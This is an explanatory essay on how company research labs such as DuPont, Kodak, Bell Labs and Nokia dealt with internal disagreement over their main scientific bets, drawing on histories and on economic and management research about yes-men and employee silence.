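# How industrial research labs handle internal disagreement about their core scientific bets

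## What is a core scientific bet, and who in a company lab decides it?

An industrial research lab is a research organisation that a company owns and pays for. Bell Labs belonged to the American telephone company AT&T, Xerox PARC belonged to the copier maker Xerox, and Google DeepMind belongs to Google. German chemical firms built early industrial labs in the nineteenth century, and American electrical companies followed around 1900. By the middle of the twentieth century, company scientists had produced nylon, colour film and the transistor. Lab leaders have to choose what to work on years before anyone can tell which ideas will succeed, and usually some of their scientists think the choice was wrong.

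A lab makes a core scientific bet when it commits much of its money, people and reputation to one technical idea before anyone knows whether it will work. Dissent is disagreement with the lab's chosen direction from someone who works there. Unlike an outside critic, such as a professor, a dissenter has a salary at stake and usually has better information.

According to the historian Martin in *The Age of Industrial Laboratories*, companies tended to keep the classic American labs apart from production, staff them with trained scientists, and shield them from pressure for quick profits. These conditions make disagreement likely, because trained scientists have opinions about what is worth doing, and when work has a horizon of ten or twenty years, they have no early sales figures to settle an argument. But Martin also warns that labs differed a great deal. The radio company RCA, for example,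 kept research and production closely linked for much of the 1950s.

### DuPont's bet

Executives at DuPont, the American explosives and chemicals company, were already arguing about how to organise research in the early 1900s. Hamilton Barksdale created the Eastern Laboratory in 1902 to work only on high explosives. The Experimental Station, founded a year later, had a much wider brief. Hounshell (1998) recounts in *Measuring the Return on Investment in R&D* that Barksdale campaigned from 1904 to organise all the company's research like the Eastern Laboratory's, closely tied to a product. Pierre du Pont and his mentor Arthur Moxham defended the Station. The Executive Committee, which ran the company, deadlocked and kept both laboratories.

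In December 1910 Barksdale tried again, persuading the committee to ask each lab what it had added to profits over the previous three years. Eastern's director, Charles Reese, picked four successful projects and showed a return of about three dollars for every dollar spent. Irénée du Pont, who was running the Station, had nothing comparable to show and said that three years was too short a time. He had a point, because a three-year window was bound to favour the lab doing short projects. Barksdale became general manager in 1911 and put Reese in charge of both labs. Reese then spent about eight years building the kind of large central organisation that Barksdale disliked. By 1915 Pierre du Pont had replaced Barksdale as general manager.

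The bet that led to nylon began in December 1926, when Charles Stine, director of DuPont's Chemical Department, sent the Executive Committee a memo proposing "pure science work", meaning research to discover new facts instead of applying known ones to DuPont's existing products. The committee approved a modified version in March 1927. Distillations' *Nylon*, a magazine history of the fibre, reports that the committee granted $25,000 a month, told Stine to hire 25 of the best chemists he could find, and funded a new building, which DuPont's chemists nicknamed Purity Hall. Joyce (1983), in *Elmer Keiser Bolton*, puts the authorisation at $250,000. Either way, it was a small bet for a company that spent $1 million on rayon research in 1934 alone, though the group Stine assembled depended on it entirely.

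Stine had trouble hiring because academic chemists doubted that a company would leave them alone. His most important hire was Wallace Carothers, a young Harvard lecturer, who arrived in 1928 with a promise, according to Martin, that nobody would make him do practical work. Carothers brought his own scientific bet. Chemists disagreed about what sticky, resinous materials were made of. Some thought they were colloids, complicated mixtures with no single large molecule, while the German chemist Hermann Staudinger argued that they were very long chains. Carothers proposed to settle the question by building chains from small molecules with a reactive group at each end, so that he would know exactly what he had made.

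The programme stayed limited to pure research for about two years. Stine moved up to the Executive Committee, and in 1930 Elmer Bolton, who had run research for the dyestuffs business, took over the Chemical Department. Bolton wanted research to produce products. He had wanted a synthetic rubber since 1925, and while still Stine's deputy he had asked Carothers to start work on two chemicals made from acetylene. That work led to neoprene, which DuPont announced in 1931. Meanwhile, in April 1930, Julian Hill of Carothers's group touched a rod to a molten polyester and drew out a long thread. Two weeks later the group found that such threads became much stronger when stretched, which made a synthetic textile fibre look possible. But the polyesters melted at too low a temperature and dissolved too easily, the one polyamide the group had made seemed impossible to spin, and the fibre work stopped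 in late 1932.

Early in 1934 Bolton urged Carothers to look at it again. Carothers guessed that the polyamide's six-carbon units had been curling up into rings instead of joining end to end. He tried a nine-carbon unit, which should not curl, and got a fibre that resembled silk in strength and pliability. Within a year the group had two leading candidates, polyamides 5,10 and 6,6 (the numbers count the carbon atoms in the two ingredients). Carothers preferred 5,10, which spun cleanly, but Bolton wanted 6,6. As Joyce explains, the only practical source of one of the 5,10 ingredients was castor oil, and Bolton thought that a fibre with such a large market could not depend on it. Chemists could make both ingredients of 6,6 from benzene, which would always be plentiful. Carothers's mental health was failing and he was often away from the lab. Bolton's choice prevailed, and polyamide 6,6 became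 nylon.

In a memoir written as a tribute, Joyce calls this decision "bold and visionary". The sales support that judgment, but they do not show that Carothers was wrong. Once Bolton had won, everyone in the group worked on 6,6, so nobody can say how 5,10 would have done with the same effort. Most stories of a lab leader overruling a doubter lack a comparison of this kind.

### Who holds the decision

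The decision on a bet may rest with the research director, the heads of the product divisions whose budgets pay for the work, or the chief executive and the committee around him. Formal titles are a poor guide to who decides, and tracing how the work is funded is a better one.

At DuPont in the late 1920s, each general manager ran a product business and set its research spending in his own way. One went by the weight of product his department made, another by sales, another by earnings, and another by instinct. In 1930 the company decided to tie research spending to sales. The Executive Committee soon suspected that general managers, whom it judged on their profit-and-loss statements, were cutting research to keep those statements attractive. A manager in that position can end a project without judging its chemistry, which leaves the chemist with no scientific objection to rebut.

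In 1934 the committee, led by Walter Carpenter, changed the rule. DuPont would fund any "well conceived" project that it was prepared to pursue "with perseverance, enthusiasm, and ability". The committee still required a projected 15 per cent return from new factories, but not from research. Objections to a project now had to concern its scientific, technical or commercial merit, and research managers were the main judges of that. The policy lasted until the mid-1960s. Hounshell thinks it worked because the executives of that generation understood the science well enough to judge it. When their successors could not, they turned to elaborate financial projections, which he calls "largely an act of desperation". If he is right, a dissenter needs not only a hearing but also someone with authority over the money who can understand the objection.

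George Eastman, the founder of the American photography company Kodak, hired the English chemist C. E. Kenneth Mees in 1912 to build a research laboratory. Mees reported directly to Eastman and got his budget from him (Sturchio 2020, *Festschrift*). For the first few years, top management approved spending as the need arose, and the laboratory got an annual budget only at the end of the First World War (Clarke 1971, *Charles Edward Kenneth Mees*). Eastman also agreed to decide personally which scientific papers the lab could publish, because of fears that the Legal, Patent and Sales departments would refuse any paper they did not understand.

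The arrangement removed three sets of objectors and left the lab dependent on Eastman's interests alone. Mees recalled that Eastman did not care about the science of photography as such and wanted "new products and profit".

### Mees's case for letting researchers choose

Mees himself would have put the decision much lower in the company. In a 1935 talk he ranked the people who might decide what research to do, from best to worst. The man doing the research was first, followed by the head of his department, who knew the subject. The research director was third and "probably wrong more than half the time". Then came a committee, which was wrong most of the time, and last a committee of vice presidents, which was "wrong all the time".

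The joke's point is that people higher in the hierarchy know less about a problem but have more power to stop work on it. Mees wrote that a lab could not count on hiring geniuses and had to get its results from well-trained average men working together. He expected researchers left alone to drift into helping with the company's technical problems rather than into pure theory, so he told his division heads not to neglect theoretical questions that came up along the way. Clarke gives the example of Kenneth Hickman, whom Kodak assigned to measure the solvent and moisture left in film base. The work led Hickman to high-vacuum distillation, and then to a method of extracting vitamins from natural oils, which became a subsidiary business.

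Mees also chaired weekly conferences at which specialists presented their work and colleagues criticised it freely. This is the friendly recollection of Clarke, a former Kodak chemist. Martin describes a more secretive place, where researchers spoke of a "silver curtain" between departments. Both descriptions may be accurate, since the conferences brought together people already working on the same problem.

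But Kodak's researchers chose their problems within a field that Eastman had chosen for them. Mees also held that the most important decision in research was which projects to pursue and which to drop, and in practice much of that fell to the research director, whom he had ranked third. In a well-known misjudgment under Mees, Kodak repeatedly turned down Chester Carlson's dry copying process, which later became the basis of Xerox. Eastman's biographer Elizabeth Brayer, whom Sturchio quotes, attributes this to Mees being "essentially a chemical man" judging an invention based on physics. The episode is consistent with Mees's low opinion of research directors, but letting researchers choose their own projects might not have done better, because photographic chemists will mostly choose photographic chemistry.

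### Are scientists and companies bound to clash?

Around 1960, most sociologists who studied scientists in industry saw a conflict between scientific norms and employers' demands. Robert Merton had argued in 1942 that the norms of science include sharing results openly and judging claims on evidence, whoever makes them. Simon Marcson's *The Scientist in American Industry* (1960) and William Kornhauser's *Scientists in Industry* (1962) examined what happened when people trained in those norms worked for firms that wanted secrecy, deadlines and obedience. Marcson contrasted the authority of colleagues, which scientists accept because it rests on competence, with the authority of executives, which rests on position. Kornhauser saw a lasting strain between professional independence and company control, but thought labs could ease it through compromises such as a separate promotion ladder for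 scientists who did not want to become managers.

Shapin argued in *Who is the Industrial Scientist?* (2004), and later in his book *The Scientific Life*, that the sociologists had greatly exaggerated the conflict. They had taken Merton's norms as a description of what scientists want, and assumed that anyone who left a university must miss academic life. Shapin cited the writings of people who ran industrial labs, notably Mees. These managers worried about too much organisation and gave researchers considerable freedom, because they knew that nobody could schedule a discovery. Many of their recruits had never wanted to be professors.

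Shapin's case is weakened by its reliance on testimony from managers. The book calls this testimony "the view from the managers", but an earlier version called it the view from the shop floor, as the London Review of Books pointed out. Research directors have good reason to describe their labs as free, and the people they overruled did not usually write management books giving their own side.

The DuPont case partly supports each side. The chemists who hesitated to join Stine had the worries that Marcson and Kornhauser described. But the argument over nylon was between two scientists, rather than a scientist and a businessman. Bolton had a Harvard doctorate in organic chemistry and had done two years of research in Berlin. He and Carothers had much the same training and disagreed about a molecule. Even if Kornhauser and Marcson were right about the strain, it explains complaints about freedom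 and publication better than disputes over which idea to back.

### Three kinds of disagreement

Those disputes may be about whether an idea will work or whether it suits the company. In 1932 Carothers's group thought it could not spin a polyamide, but a 1934 experiment with a nine-carbon unit showed that it could. Barksdale objected on business grounds that the Experimental Station's work was too broad and too slow to pay. Bell Labs management barred Karl Jansky from further work on radio astronomy, a field he had just founded, because it lay outside the lab's business, according to Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great*.

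They may also disagree about whether anyone should do the work at all. A DuPont chemist before the First World War could have correctly judged the company's research on smokeless powder to be sound science and very good business, and still not have wanted to make better propellants for guns. Neither an experiment nor a sales forecast would have answered his objection.

Real arguments mix technical, business and moral claims. Bolton argued for polyamide 6,6 on the basis of the company's supply of raw materials, but his case also depended on a technical prediction that his chemists could learn to spin it. The distinction still matters because it determines how a claim can be answered. A lab can test whether a method will fail, while whoever speaks for the firm decides whether the method suits it. There may be no obvious person or body to take a moral objection to.

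The same mixture exists at frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their products come almost directly out of their research, so a scientific bet there is also a bet on the business. A few of these companies do much of the research in interpretability, which tries to explain an AI model's behaviour from its internal workings, and they have had their own disagreements about which methods to back.

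### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) supplied the usual terms for what a dissenter can do. Voice is trying to change an organisation from inside by speaking up. Exit is leaving it, with or without speaking up first. Carothers used voice when he argued for polyamide 5,10. The physicist Edward Condon tried voice and then exit. He joined the electrical company Westinghouse hoping to build up fundamental research there, met sceptical managers, and left for a government post during the Second World War, partly out of frustration, Martin writes.

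Hirschman was mainly interested in how leaving and arguing affect each other. People who can easily leave have less reason to stay and argue, but their arguments are harder to ignore because they might leave. Companies know this and sometimes fire people before they can resign. At the end of 1891 Eastman discovered that Henry Reichenbach, his leading chemist, was planning with two colleagues to start a competing business, and fired all three.

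With either choice, the company at least learns that something is wrong. A scientist who doubts the bet can also keep working on it and say nothing.

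## Why do researchers keep doubts to themselves?

When nobody in a lab objects to its core bet, the researchers may be hiding their doubts or may not have any. Researchers sometimes gain by telling the boss what she already thinks, and sometimes expect to be punished for telling her anything else. In other labs they agree with her, because the people who would have objected never took the job. Economists have mostly studied rewards and hiring with formal models. The evidence on punishment comes from surveys, experiments and interviews by management researchers.

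### Rewards for agreeing

Canice Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed how an ordinary way of rewarding people can make them echo their boss. In the model, a boss asks a researcher to estimate a number she needs, such as how far a new process will raise a factory's yield. The harder he works, the more accurate his answer. But she cannot see how hard he works, and nobody will learn the true number in time to check his answer. She does have a rough estimate of her own, so she rewards him when his report comes close enough to it, as de Bettignies and Zabojnik (2013) describe the rule in *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations*.

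This gives him a reason to measure carefully, since a careful measurement is more likely than a lazy guess to be close to another estimate of the same thing. As long as he knows nothing about her opinion, his best report is his honest one. But once he gets a hint of what she thinks, he can use it to earn the reward.

In an example with made-up numbers, a researcher's experiments point to a gain of 2 percentage points. He has heard a rumour that his boss expects 10, and the rumour is correct. His experiments have a variance (average squared error) of 1, while her estimate of the gain is less accurate, with a variance of 3. The rumour, as a guide to her estimate, has a variance of 4. All the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and nobody had any reason beforehand to expect one figure over another.

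To earn the reward, he has to guess her estimate, whatever the yield turns out to be. His own result differs from her estimate by his error plus hers, so its variance as a guide to her estimate is 1 + 3 = 4. The rumour also has a variance of 4, so his best report is halfway between his result and the rumour, at 6.

If he had reported 2, she would have given his figure three times the weight of her own, because its variance is a third of hers, and concluded that the gain was (3 × 2 + 10) / 4 = 4. Instead he reports 6. Even if she knows exactly how he shades his reports, she cannot fully correct for it. She can double his report and subtract her own estimate to get 2 × 6 − 10 = 2, but that figure includes the rumour's error as well as the experiment's, and she does not know how accurate the rumour was this time. Its variance is 1 + 4 = 5, compared with 3 for her own estimate, so she gives it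 less weight and concludes that the gain is (3 × 2 + 5 × 10) / 8 = 7.

Over many such cases, the variance of her final estimate would be 3 with no reports, 0.75 with honest ones and about 1.9 with shaded ones. Shading therefore loses about half of what she could have learned from the experiments. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay and accept less effort in return for honesty. The desire to conform also tends to move decisions towards the top, because it makes reports from below less useful.

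In *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins model employees competing for promotion and find that they become yes-men when the supervisor starts with a strong opinion and little information arrives later. Core scientific bets tend to meet both conditions, because a director who has committed her lab to a ten-year programme usually has a strong opinion and may wait years for a decisive result.

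Other economists dispute how general the problem is. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that a well-designed contract can get the worker both to make an effort and to report truthfully. That solves Prendergast's problem in theory, but a researcher's prospects usually depend on many informal judgments that no contract lists. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, describe the opposite distortion. If only the researcher knows how good his information is, he may disagree with the boss just to look able.

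In Prendergast's model, a boss should hide her opinion until the reports are in, yet the economist Robin Hanson points out in Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* that most real bosses with yes-men make their opinions plain. At Bell Labs, for instance, everyone knew what Jack Morton, who ran electronics development, thought of putting very large circuits on one chip. Hanson suggests that a boss's own superiors judge her partly by whether her subordinates agree with her. A manager judged this way wants her staff to know her opinion before they report.

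Hiding an opinion also has drawbacks. In de Bettignies and Zabojnik's model, a worker who does not know what the manager knows may waste effort rediscovering it, but a worker who does know may put in less effort because his work adds less. A director who has already spent the lab's budget on a core bet can hardly hide her opinion of it.

All of these are theoretical papers. They show that shading can pay, without measuring how often researchers do it.

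### Hiring people who agree

*On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)* (Van den Steen, 2010) explains how people in an organisation can come to agree without anyone hiding their doubts. Suppose a lab has bet on one method. One applicant thinks the method has a 70 per cent chance of working, and another, equally able, thinks 30 per cent. If both would share in a success, the believer expects that share to be worth more than twice as much as the sceptic does, so he is keener to join. The manager also prefers him because she expects him to make the choices she would make, whereas she would have to supervise or persuade the sceptic. Once hired, employees learn from the same experiments, which the manager has largely chosen, and their beliefs move closer together.

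Van den Steen's model predicts that beliefs will be most alike among a firm's more important employees. It predicts the same for older and more successful firms whose employees make important decisions and whose managers have strong beliefs. A well-established lab with a committed director fits that description closely. Agreement also persists as employees leave and others replace them. Van den Steen warns that success may produce shared beliefs, which complicates the familiar claim that strong cultures make firms successful.

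The earlier working-paper version of *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)* argues that shared beliefs save a firm much of the trouble of getting employees to do what managers want, but that, from an outsider's point of view, firms on average invest too much in being alike. A manager who is sure of her method thinks that every recruit who agrees with her is right, while an outsider who is less sure would value that agreement less.

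DuPont and Kodak may both have attracted researchers who already agreed with their approach. Chemists who distrusted company research tended to stay away from Stine's group at DuPont, and Kodak's chemists may have needed no pressure to pass over Carlson's copying process. The AI company Anthropic is a likely present-day case, as it has attracted people who already shared its founders' worries about AI.

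It is hard to tell whether people joined a group because they shared its beliefs or adopted those beliefs after joining. Klein (2007), in *Formation of Beliefs About Markets*, asks whether studying sociology turns people to the left or whether people on the left choose sociology. He cites a study by Rafael Di Tella, Sebastian Galiani and Ernesto Schargrodsky that avoided this problem by comparing otherwise similar squatters, some of whom had received legal title to their land more or less by luck. Those with titles held more pro-market beliefs, so institutions can change people's beliefs as well as attract people who already hold them. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on scientists in company labs.

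Early agreement can also make researchers reluctant to voice doubts later. Li and Van den Steen (2019), in *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?*, model how shared beliefs give rise to norms, which people may then enforce even against their own beliefs. They find this more likely in attractive organisations, presumably because members have more to lose by falling out with colleagues. Researchers at a lab that began with sincere believers could therefore end up defending a bet that many of them privately doubt.

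### What happens to people who object

Researchers who study speaking up at work distinguish supportive voice, which defends existing policies, from challenging voice, which tries to change them. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) compared how managers respond to each in one field study and two experiments. The field study (summarised in Institute for PR's *Upward Communication*) covered 281 managers of 281 restaurants and the supervisors who rated their performance. Burris found that bosses gave lower performance ratings to people who challenged more and endorsed their ideas less. Bosses also tended to see challengers as less loyal and more threatening.

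The restaurant data don't rule out that weak managers complain more, or about worse things. Nextgov's *The challenge for bosses* describes one of the experiments, which partly addressed this by making the objector right. Teams of four students had to make a supply-chain decision. Everyone received facts that favoured one option, but one member also received facts showing that another was better and was told to make their views known. The more often team members challenged the apparent best option, the lower the leader tended to rate their performance and the less valuable the leader found their comments. Burris told half of the teams that the informed member had special expertise. Leaders were more likely to value an expert's comments, but they still penalised experts who challenged often.

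Burris did not control how often or how tactfully each student objected, so some leaders may have given students lower ratings because their manner was tiresome. The students also worked together only briefly and had no shared history, whereas a research director may know from experience which objectors are worth hearing. Still, the result is discouraging for specialists, whose knowledge is supposed to protect them. Nextgov also describes a 1950s experiment with Navy bomber crews, in which 94 per cent accepted the correct answer when the pilot knew it, 80 per cent when the navigator did, and 63 per cent when the gunner did.

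Earlier studies had found that speaking up can help employees as well as harm them. Burris, Detert and Romney (2013), in *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard*, tried to reconcile these findings by looking at performance ratings and dismissals. Companies also benefit when employees speak up. In NC State's *Why Do Leaders Like Bootlickers* (2025), the management professor Bradley Kirkman says that speaking up to challenge leaders makes employees more creative and innovative and leads them to share more knowledge. He also co-wrote two newer studies on why leaders still fail to encourage it. Detert, Burris and colleagues (2013), in *Voice Flows to and around Leaders*, found that speaking up can help or hurt a unit's performance, depending on whether people take their concerns to superiors or peers, and inside or outside the unit.

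Employees need not have seen anyone punished to stay quiet. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, ran four studies of the beliefs that people take for granted about speaking up. They started with interviews in a large corporation, where employees held back even suggestions meant to help the company, and then used a survey to see whether the same beliefs existed elsewhere. From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012), a reader's notes on the paper, lists the five beliefs they identified:

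- The boss identifies with the current way of doing things and will take criticism of it personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- You should not go over your boss's head.
- You should not embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up damages your career.

These beliefs helped explain silence that other known causes could not account for. Only the last one is directly about punishment. According to the study, quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, people often feel "a sense of inappropriateness" rather than intense fear. That makes the beliefs hard for a well-meaning manager to change, because some employees will hold them however she behaves.

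The rule about solid data is especially harmful in research. Early doubts about a core bet are usually hunches, and by the time a researcher has data to support one, the lab may have spent years and a lot of money on the bet. Carothers returned to polyamides in 1934 with only a guess to go on.

### Nokia's late phones

Nokia made half of the world's smartphones in 2007, when Apple launched the iPhone, but by 2010 it was losing badly. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) draws on 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts about the years from 2005 to 2010. Although Nokia's engineers were developing products rather than doing basic science, the company had bet on its own operating systems, the ageing Symbian and a planned successor called MeeGo, and its executives relied on engineers' forecasts of when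 the software would be ready.

Nokia's strategists knew about the iPhone roughly a year ahead and had fairly good specifications, so ignorance of the competition does not explain Nokia's failure. The chief executive raised touch screens at every executive meeting, and he and his colleagues pressed middle managers to deliver quickly. The managers promised dates they privately doubted.

Interviewees had reasons to be afraid. They described a chairman who shouted at people in front of their colleagues and an executive who hit a table so hard that fruit flew off it. One software manager remembered hearing an absurdly optimistic deadline in a meeting. He thought of objecting, felt his heart race, and kept quiet. Another described a supervisor who told staff to move the points on a chart to make progress look better, and then presented the chart to senior executives. One unit said nothing about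 its expected delay because it thought another unit would slip first, giving it an excuse to take six more weeks.

As a result, phones ran one or two years late, but people always said they were a month or two from completion. A top manager explained that this was why nobody started improvements that would have taken six months. Executives kept asking for new models, and engineers patched Symbian to suit each one instead of rebuilding it.

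Top managers also kept their worries from the people below them. One knew that Nokia had to replace Symbian but would not say so publicly for fear of hurting sales, and thought that employees needed to keep believing in it. Executives publicly belittled the iPhone for lacking 3G, the faster mobile data connection of the time, and several middle managers gave the same reason for having thought it a bad phone. As a result, the people building the software were under pressure but felt little of the alarm behind it.

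Some people at Nokia did object. One software executive said he lost responsibilities after reporting what was feasible, because someone else always promised more. Another, who could be blunt because he had made millions at the company, confronted top managers and was sidelined. Most of his colleagues had more to lose. Finland had few employers of Nokia's standing, so threatening to quit gave them little leverage.

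Nokia's top managers had almost no software expertise. With more, they might have seen that the reports were misleading. Vuori and Huy contrast them with Steve Jobs at Apple, who also frightened people but worked closely enough on the iPhone that staff could not easily mislead him. Hounshell made a similar point about DuPont's executives. If the comparison with Apple is fair, fear was not enough by itself to make Nokia's phones fail, and it did the most damage where the people receiving the reports could not check them.

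Memory is weak evidence here. The interviews took place between late 2012 and early 2014, about two to nine years after the events, when everyone knew the outcome. A middle manager who remembers seeing the trouble but being too scared to speak looks better than one who missed it, and an executive looks better if his staff misled him. Vuori and Huy tried to limit this bias. They asked people at different levels about the same incidents, pressed for specific events rather than general impressions, and checked the answers against internal documents and nearly 1,000 articles and books. Some of the supporting evidence dates from the time of the events, including private notes from 2005 to 2007 and a 2007 news article about fear driving Nokia employees to join unions.

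They also showed their explanation to 23 of their interviewees, and 21 agreed with it. They sent a summary to 331 former managers, of whom 37 replied and 34 agreed. This agreement may partly reflect hindsight shared by people who lived through the same failure, and nearly nine in ten of the managers did not reply.

Motives are hard to establish from interviews. One Nokia manager said he had hidden problems out of fear, but he had been asked whether he did so from "pure cognitive self-interest calculation", which few people would readily admit. Other interviews suggest that rewards also played a part. A manager in a product unit said that teams competing for resources got them by promising more, or promising it earlier. And many middle managers sincerely thought that Nokia's phones were better. Vuori and Huy do not claim that fear was the only cause, and they could not have measured how much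 it contributed by studying one company, chosen as an extreme case.

### Telling the explanations apart

An observer could start by asking researchers for forecasts that nobody can trace to them. Each researcher would estimate the probability that the lab's method will reach a stated target by a stated date. The observer would then compare these forecasts with what the same group says in project reviews. If the anonymous forecasts are just as confident, the researchers probably believe in the bet. Asking newcomers in their first week, and again a year or two later, would help show whether they already believed in the bet when they arrived or came to believe in it on the job.

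If anonymous forecasts are gloomier than what researchers say openly, people are holding something back, and how their reports respond to the boss may help show why. In Prendergast's model, a researcher who wants the reward slants his reports towards his boss's opinion, so he would play down good results if she were sceptical. He should stop when he cannot find out what she thinks. A frightened researcher may keep quiet about bad news whether or not he knows her opinion, even when silence will plainly hurt him more later. One Nokia manager compared this to putting off the dentist. What happened to earlier objectors would also be useful evidence, though ratings and promotions alone cannot show whether a boss was punishing dissent or bad work.

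If staff shade their reports to please their boss, she can collect the reports before giving her own view and later judge forecasts against results. That would do little for researchers who fear for their jobs. They need to see that people who objected kept their jobs and still got promoted. A friendly boss may not be enough. Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships, study shows* reports that, contrary to the researchers' expectations, employees who were close to their managers did not raise more objections, and managers were not more receptive to the objections they raised.

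None of these measures would reveal much in a lab where almost everyone believes in the bet. Such a lab has to hire or consult people who doubt it. Experiments on devil's advocates suggest that a colleague told to argue against a plan is a poor substitute for one who thinks it is wrong. Nokia would have needed more than one remedy. An anonymous survey might have exposed the delivery dates that managers privately doubted, but managers who really thought the iPhone was a bad phone would have given the same opinion anonymously.

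## What happened when lab leaders overruled their critics?

Most of Nokia's doubters kept quiet, so its executives never had to answer them. Arguments over core bets are better documented at Bell Labs, RCA and the computer maker IBM. In some cases a critic objected and was overruled, while in others the person with doubts ran the research and could stop it. The leaders were not always wrong.

### Jack Morton and the integrated circuit

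In the late 1950s engineers built electronic circuits by soldering together separate transistors, resistors and capacitors. An integrated circuit, or microchip, puts many such components on one piece of silicon. Bell Labs had originated almost all the silicon technology behind it. But according to The Electrochemical Society Interface (2007), Texas Instruments and Fairchild Semiconductor invented the integrated circuit. Fairchild was started by engineers who had quit working for the transistor pioneer William Shockley.

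Riordan (2006), in *How Bell Labs Missed the Microchip*, blames Jack Morton, the vice president who had turned the transistor from a research curiosity into a reliable product. Morton often warned of a "tyranny of numbers", meaning that the more components a circuit has, the more likely at least one will fail.

The arithmetic supports him if components fail independently. If 99 in every 100 components are good, a chip with 100 components has about a 37 per cent chance of working (0.99¹⁰⁰). A chip with 1,000 components has about a 0.004 per cent chance, so a factory would have to make about 23,000 chips to get a good one. If it built the same circuit from ten 100-component chips, testing each and throwing away the bad ones, it would need to make only about 27.

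Bell Labs made small silicon chips, tested them, and mounted them on a base that carried very accurate tantalum resistors and capacitors. In *Organizing for Innovation* (1971), Morton was still thinking of chips with perhaps 30 components, and certainly no more than about a hundred.

But defects tend to cluster rather than occur independently, which makes large chips much more practical. Imagine a wafer, the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts its chips, with 10,000 components, 100 of them bad. If the bad ones are scattered at random and the factory cuts the wafer into ten large chips, almost certainly none will work. If the bad ones all lie in one small patch that falls inside a single chip, the other nine will work. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History Panel on Silicon Research and Development at Bell Telephone Laboratories* (2008), James Goldey, a former development manager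 at Bell Labs, recalled that people realised integrated circuits were possible once they noticed the clustering. Riordan, who questioned three veterans of the lab for the panel, said that Fairchild's engineers knew about the tyranny of numbers and went ahead anyway.

Riordan says nobody at Bell Labs overturned Morton's view because Morton was so strong and intimidating that his wrong decisions went unchallenged. Morton also had a good record. He had pushed the lab's developers towards silicon when much of their work was still on germanium, and in 1955 he cut short a business trip in Europe to come home and expand the silicon work.

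Morton's former colleagues remembered less bullying than Riordan's answer implies. Around 1960 John Atalla and Dawon Kahng at Bell Labs made the first MOS transistor, the type that nearly all chips now use, and the lab did little with it. Riordan asked Goldey, who was Atalla's manager at the time, whether Morton had played a part in that decision. Goldey replied that Morton might have favored it but had not tried to intervene. The engineers had thought of the device as a single component, slower than the best existing transistors and possibly unreliable. Goldey called their failure to see its use in integrated circuits "a big slip up". Neither he nor William Hittinger, who had co-written a leading article on the Bell design, could say whether the tyranny of numbers had influenced the choice of small chips.

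These are memories of events more than forty years earlier, but Goldey was admitting his own mistake, which makes him more believable. If he is right, Morton may not have had many opponents to silence. Bell engineers designed equipment to last forty years and cared more about reliability and performance than about fitting in more components. Van den Steen's model of shared beliefs would predict similar agreement in an old and successful lab. Riordan may still be partly right, since engineers who know what a forceful vice president thinks may never bring him a proposal he would reject.

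The small-chip design worked well in push-button telephones and in the computers that ran telephone exchanges. But it could not keep shrinking as MOS chips could, and it died out in the early 1970s, when the Bell System also adopted MOS chips. By then Hittinger was working on MOS chips at RCA. The Bell System had been under little market pressure to switch sooner. A 1956 antitrust settlement kept it out of other companies' markets, so Morton was not losing chip customers to Fairchild.

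### John Pierce and speech recognition

John Pierce, who ran a research division at Bell Labs, was himself the sceptic. He worked at the lab for thirty-five years, until 1971, according to Caltech's *John Robinson Pierce Oral History Interview* (1979). He coined the word "transistor" and supervised work on early communications satellites. In 1966 a committee he chaired persuaded the American government to stop funding machine translation research. In 1969 he attacked speech recognition in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*.

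The technical question was whether a machine could type out ordinary speech without understanding it. Pierce thought it could not, because people do not hear every word distinctly. In a passage that IEEE (2021) reproduces, he quoted the psychologist William James as saying that memory supplies much of what we think we hear. On a noisy train, a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. Pierce concluded that a general speech typewriter was impossible unless the machine had intelligence and a knowledge of English comparable to a native speaker's.

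He also thought the research was bad science. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010) quotes his complaint that the typical researcher builds an elaborate system that does very little or "flops in an obscure way", and that nobody learns anything definite from it. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment" and accused the field of using glamour and deceit to get funding.

Critics outside Bell Labs replied that programs could already recognise a hundred words with 95 per cent accuracy. They thought computers ten times faster might make such programs useful for limited tasks. They also found it disingenuous of Pierce to present his letter as an appeal to researchers when he had already ended the work in his own lab.

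Furui (2015) agrees in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, an article named after Pierce's letter, that Pierce's judgement stopped the research at Bell Labs. Liberman says Pierce halted most speech recognition research in the United States. That seems too strong, because Jelinek (2009) recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* that ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up a six-year speech project in 1971 that funded Carnegie Mellon University and several other groups.

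IBM started its own group in 1972, for an odd reason. Its managers worried that customers would one day have all the computing power they needed, and somebody suggested that speech recognition would use up a lot more. Frederick Jelinek, who soon took over the group, treated speech as a message sent through a noisy channel. Given a recorded sound A, the program looks for the sequence of words W that makes the following product as large as possible:

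P(A | W) × P(W)

The first term is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound, and the second is the probability that anyone would say those words. "Recognise speech" and "wreck a nice beach" sound much alike, so the first term hardly separates them, but the second strongly favours "recognise speech" in most conversations. The group estimated the second term by counting how often each word followed a given pair of words in a large body of text. Many reasonable three-word sequences never appeared in the text, so the program also used counts of pairs and single words to avoid treating a new sequence as impossible.

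Jelinek's program partly answers Pierce's argument about knowledge. It used expectations about what people were likely to say, as Pierce thought any recogniser must, but it got them from word counts instead of understanding. Even Jelinek's group was "sure" for years that grammar would work better than counting words.

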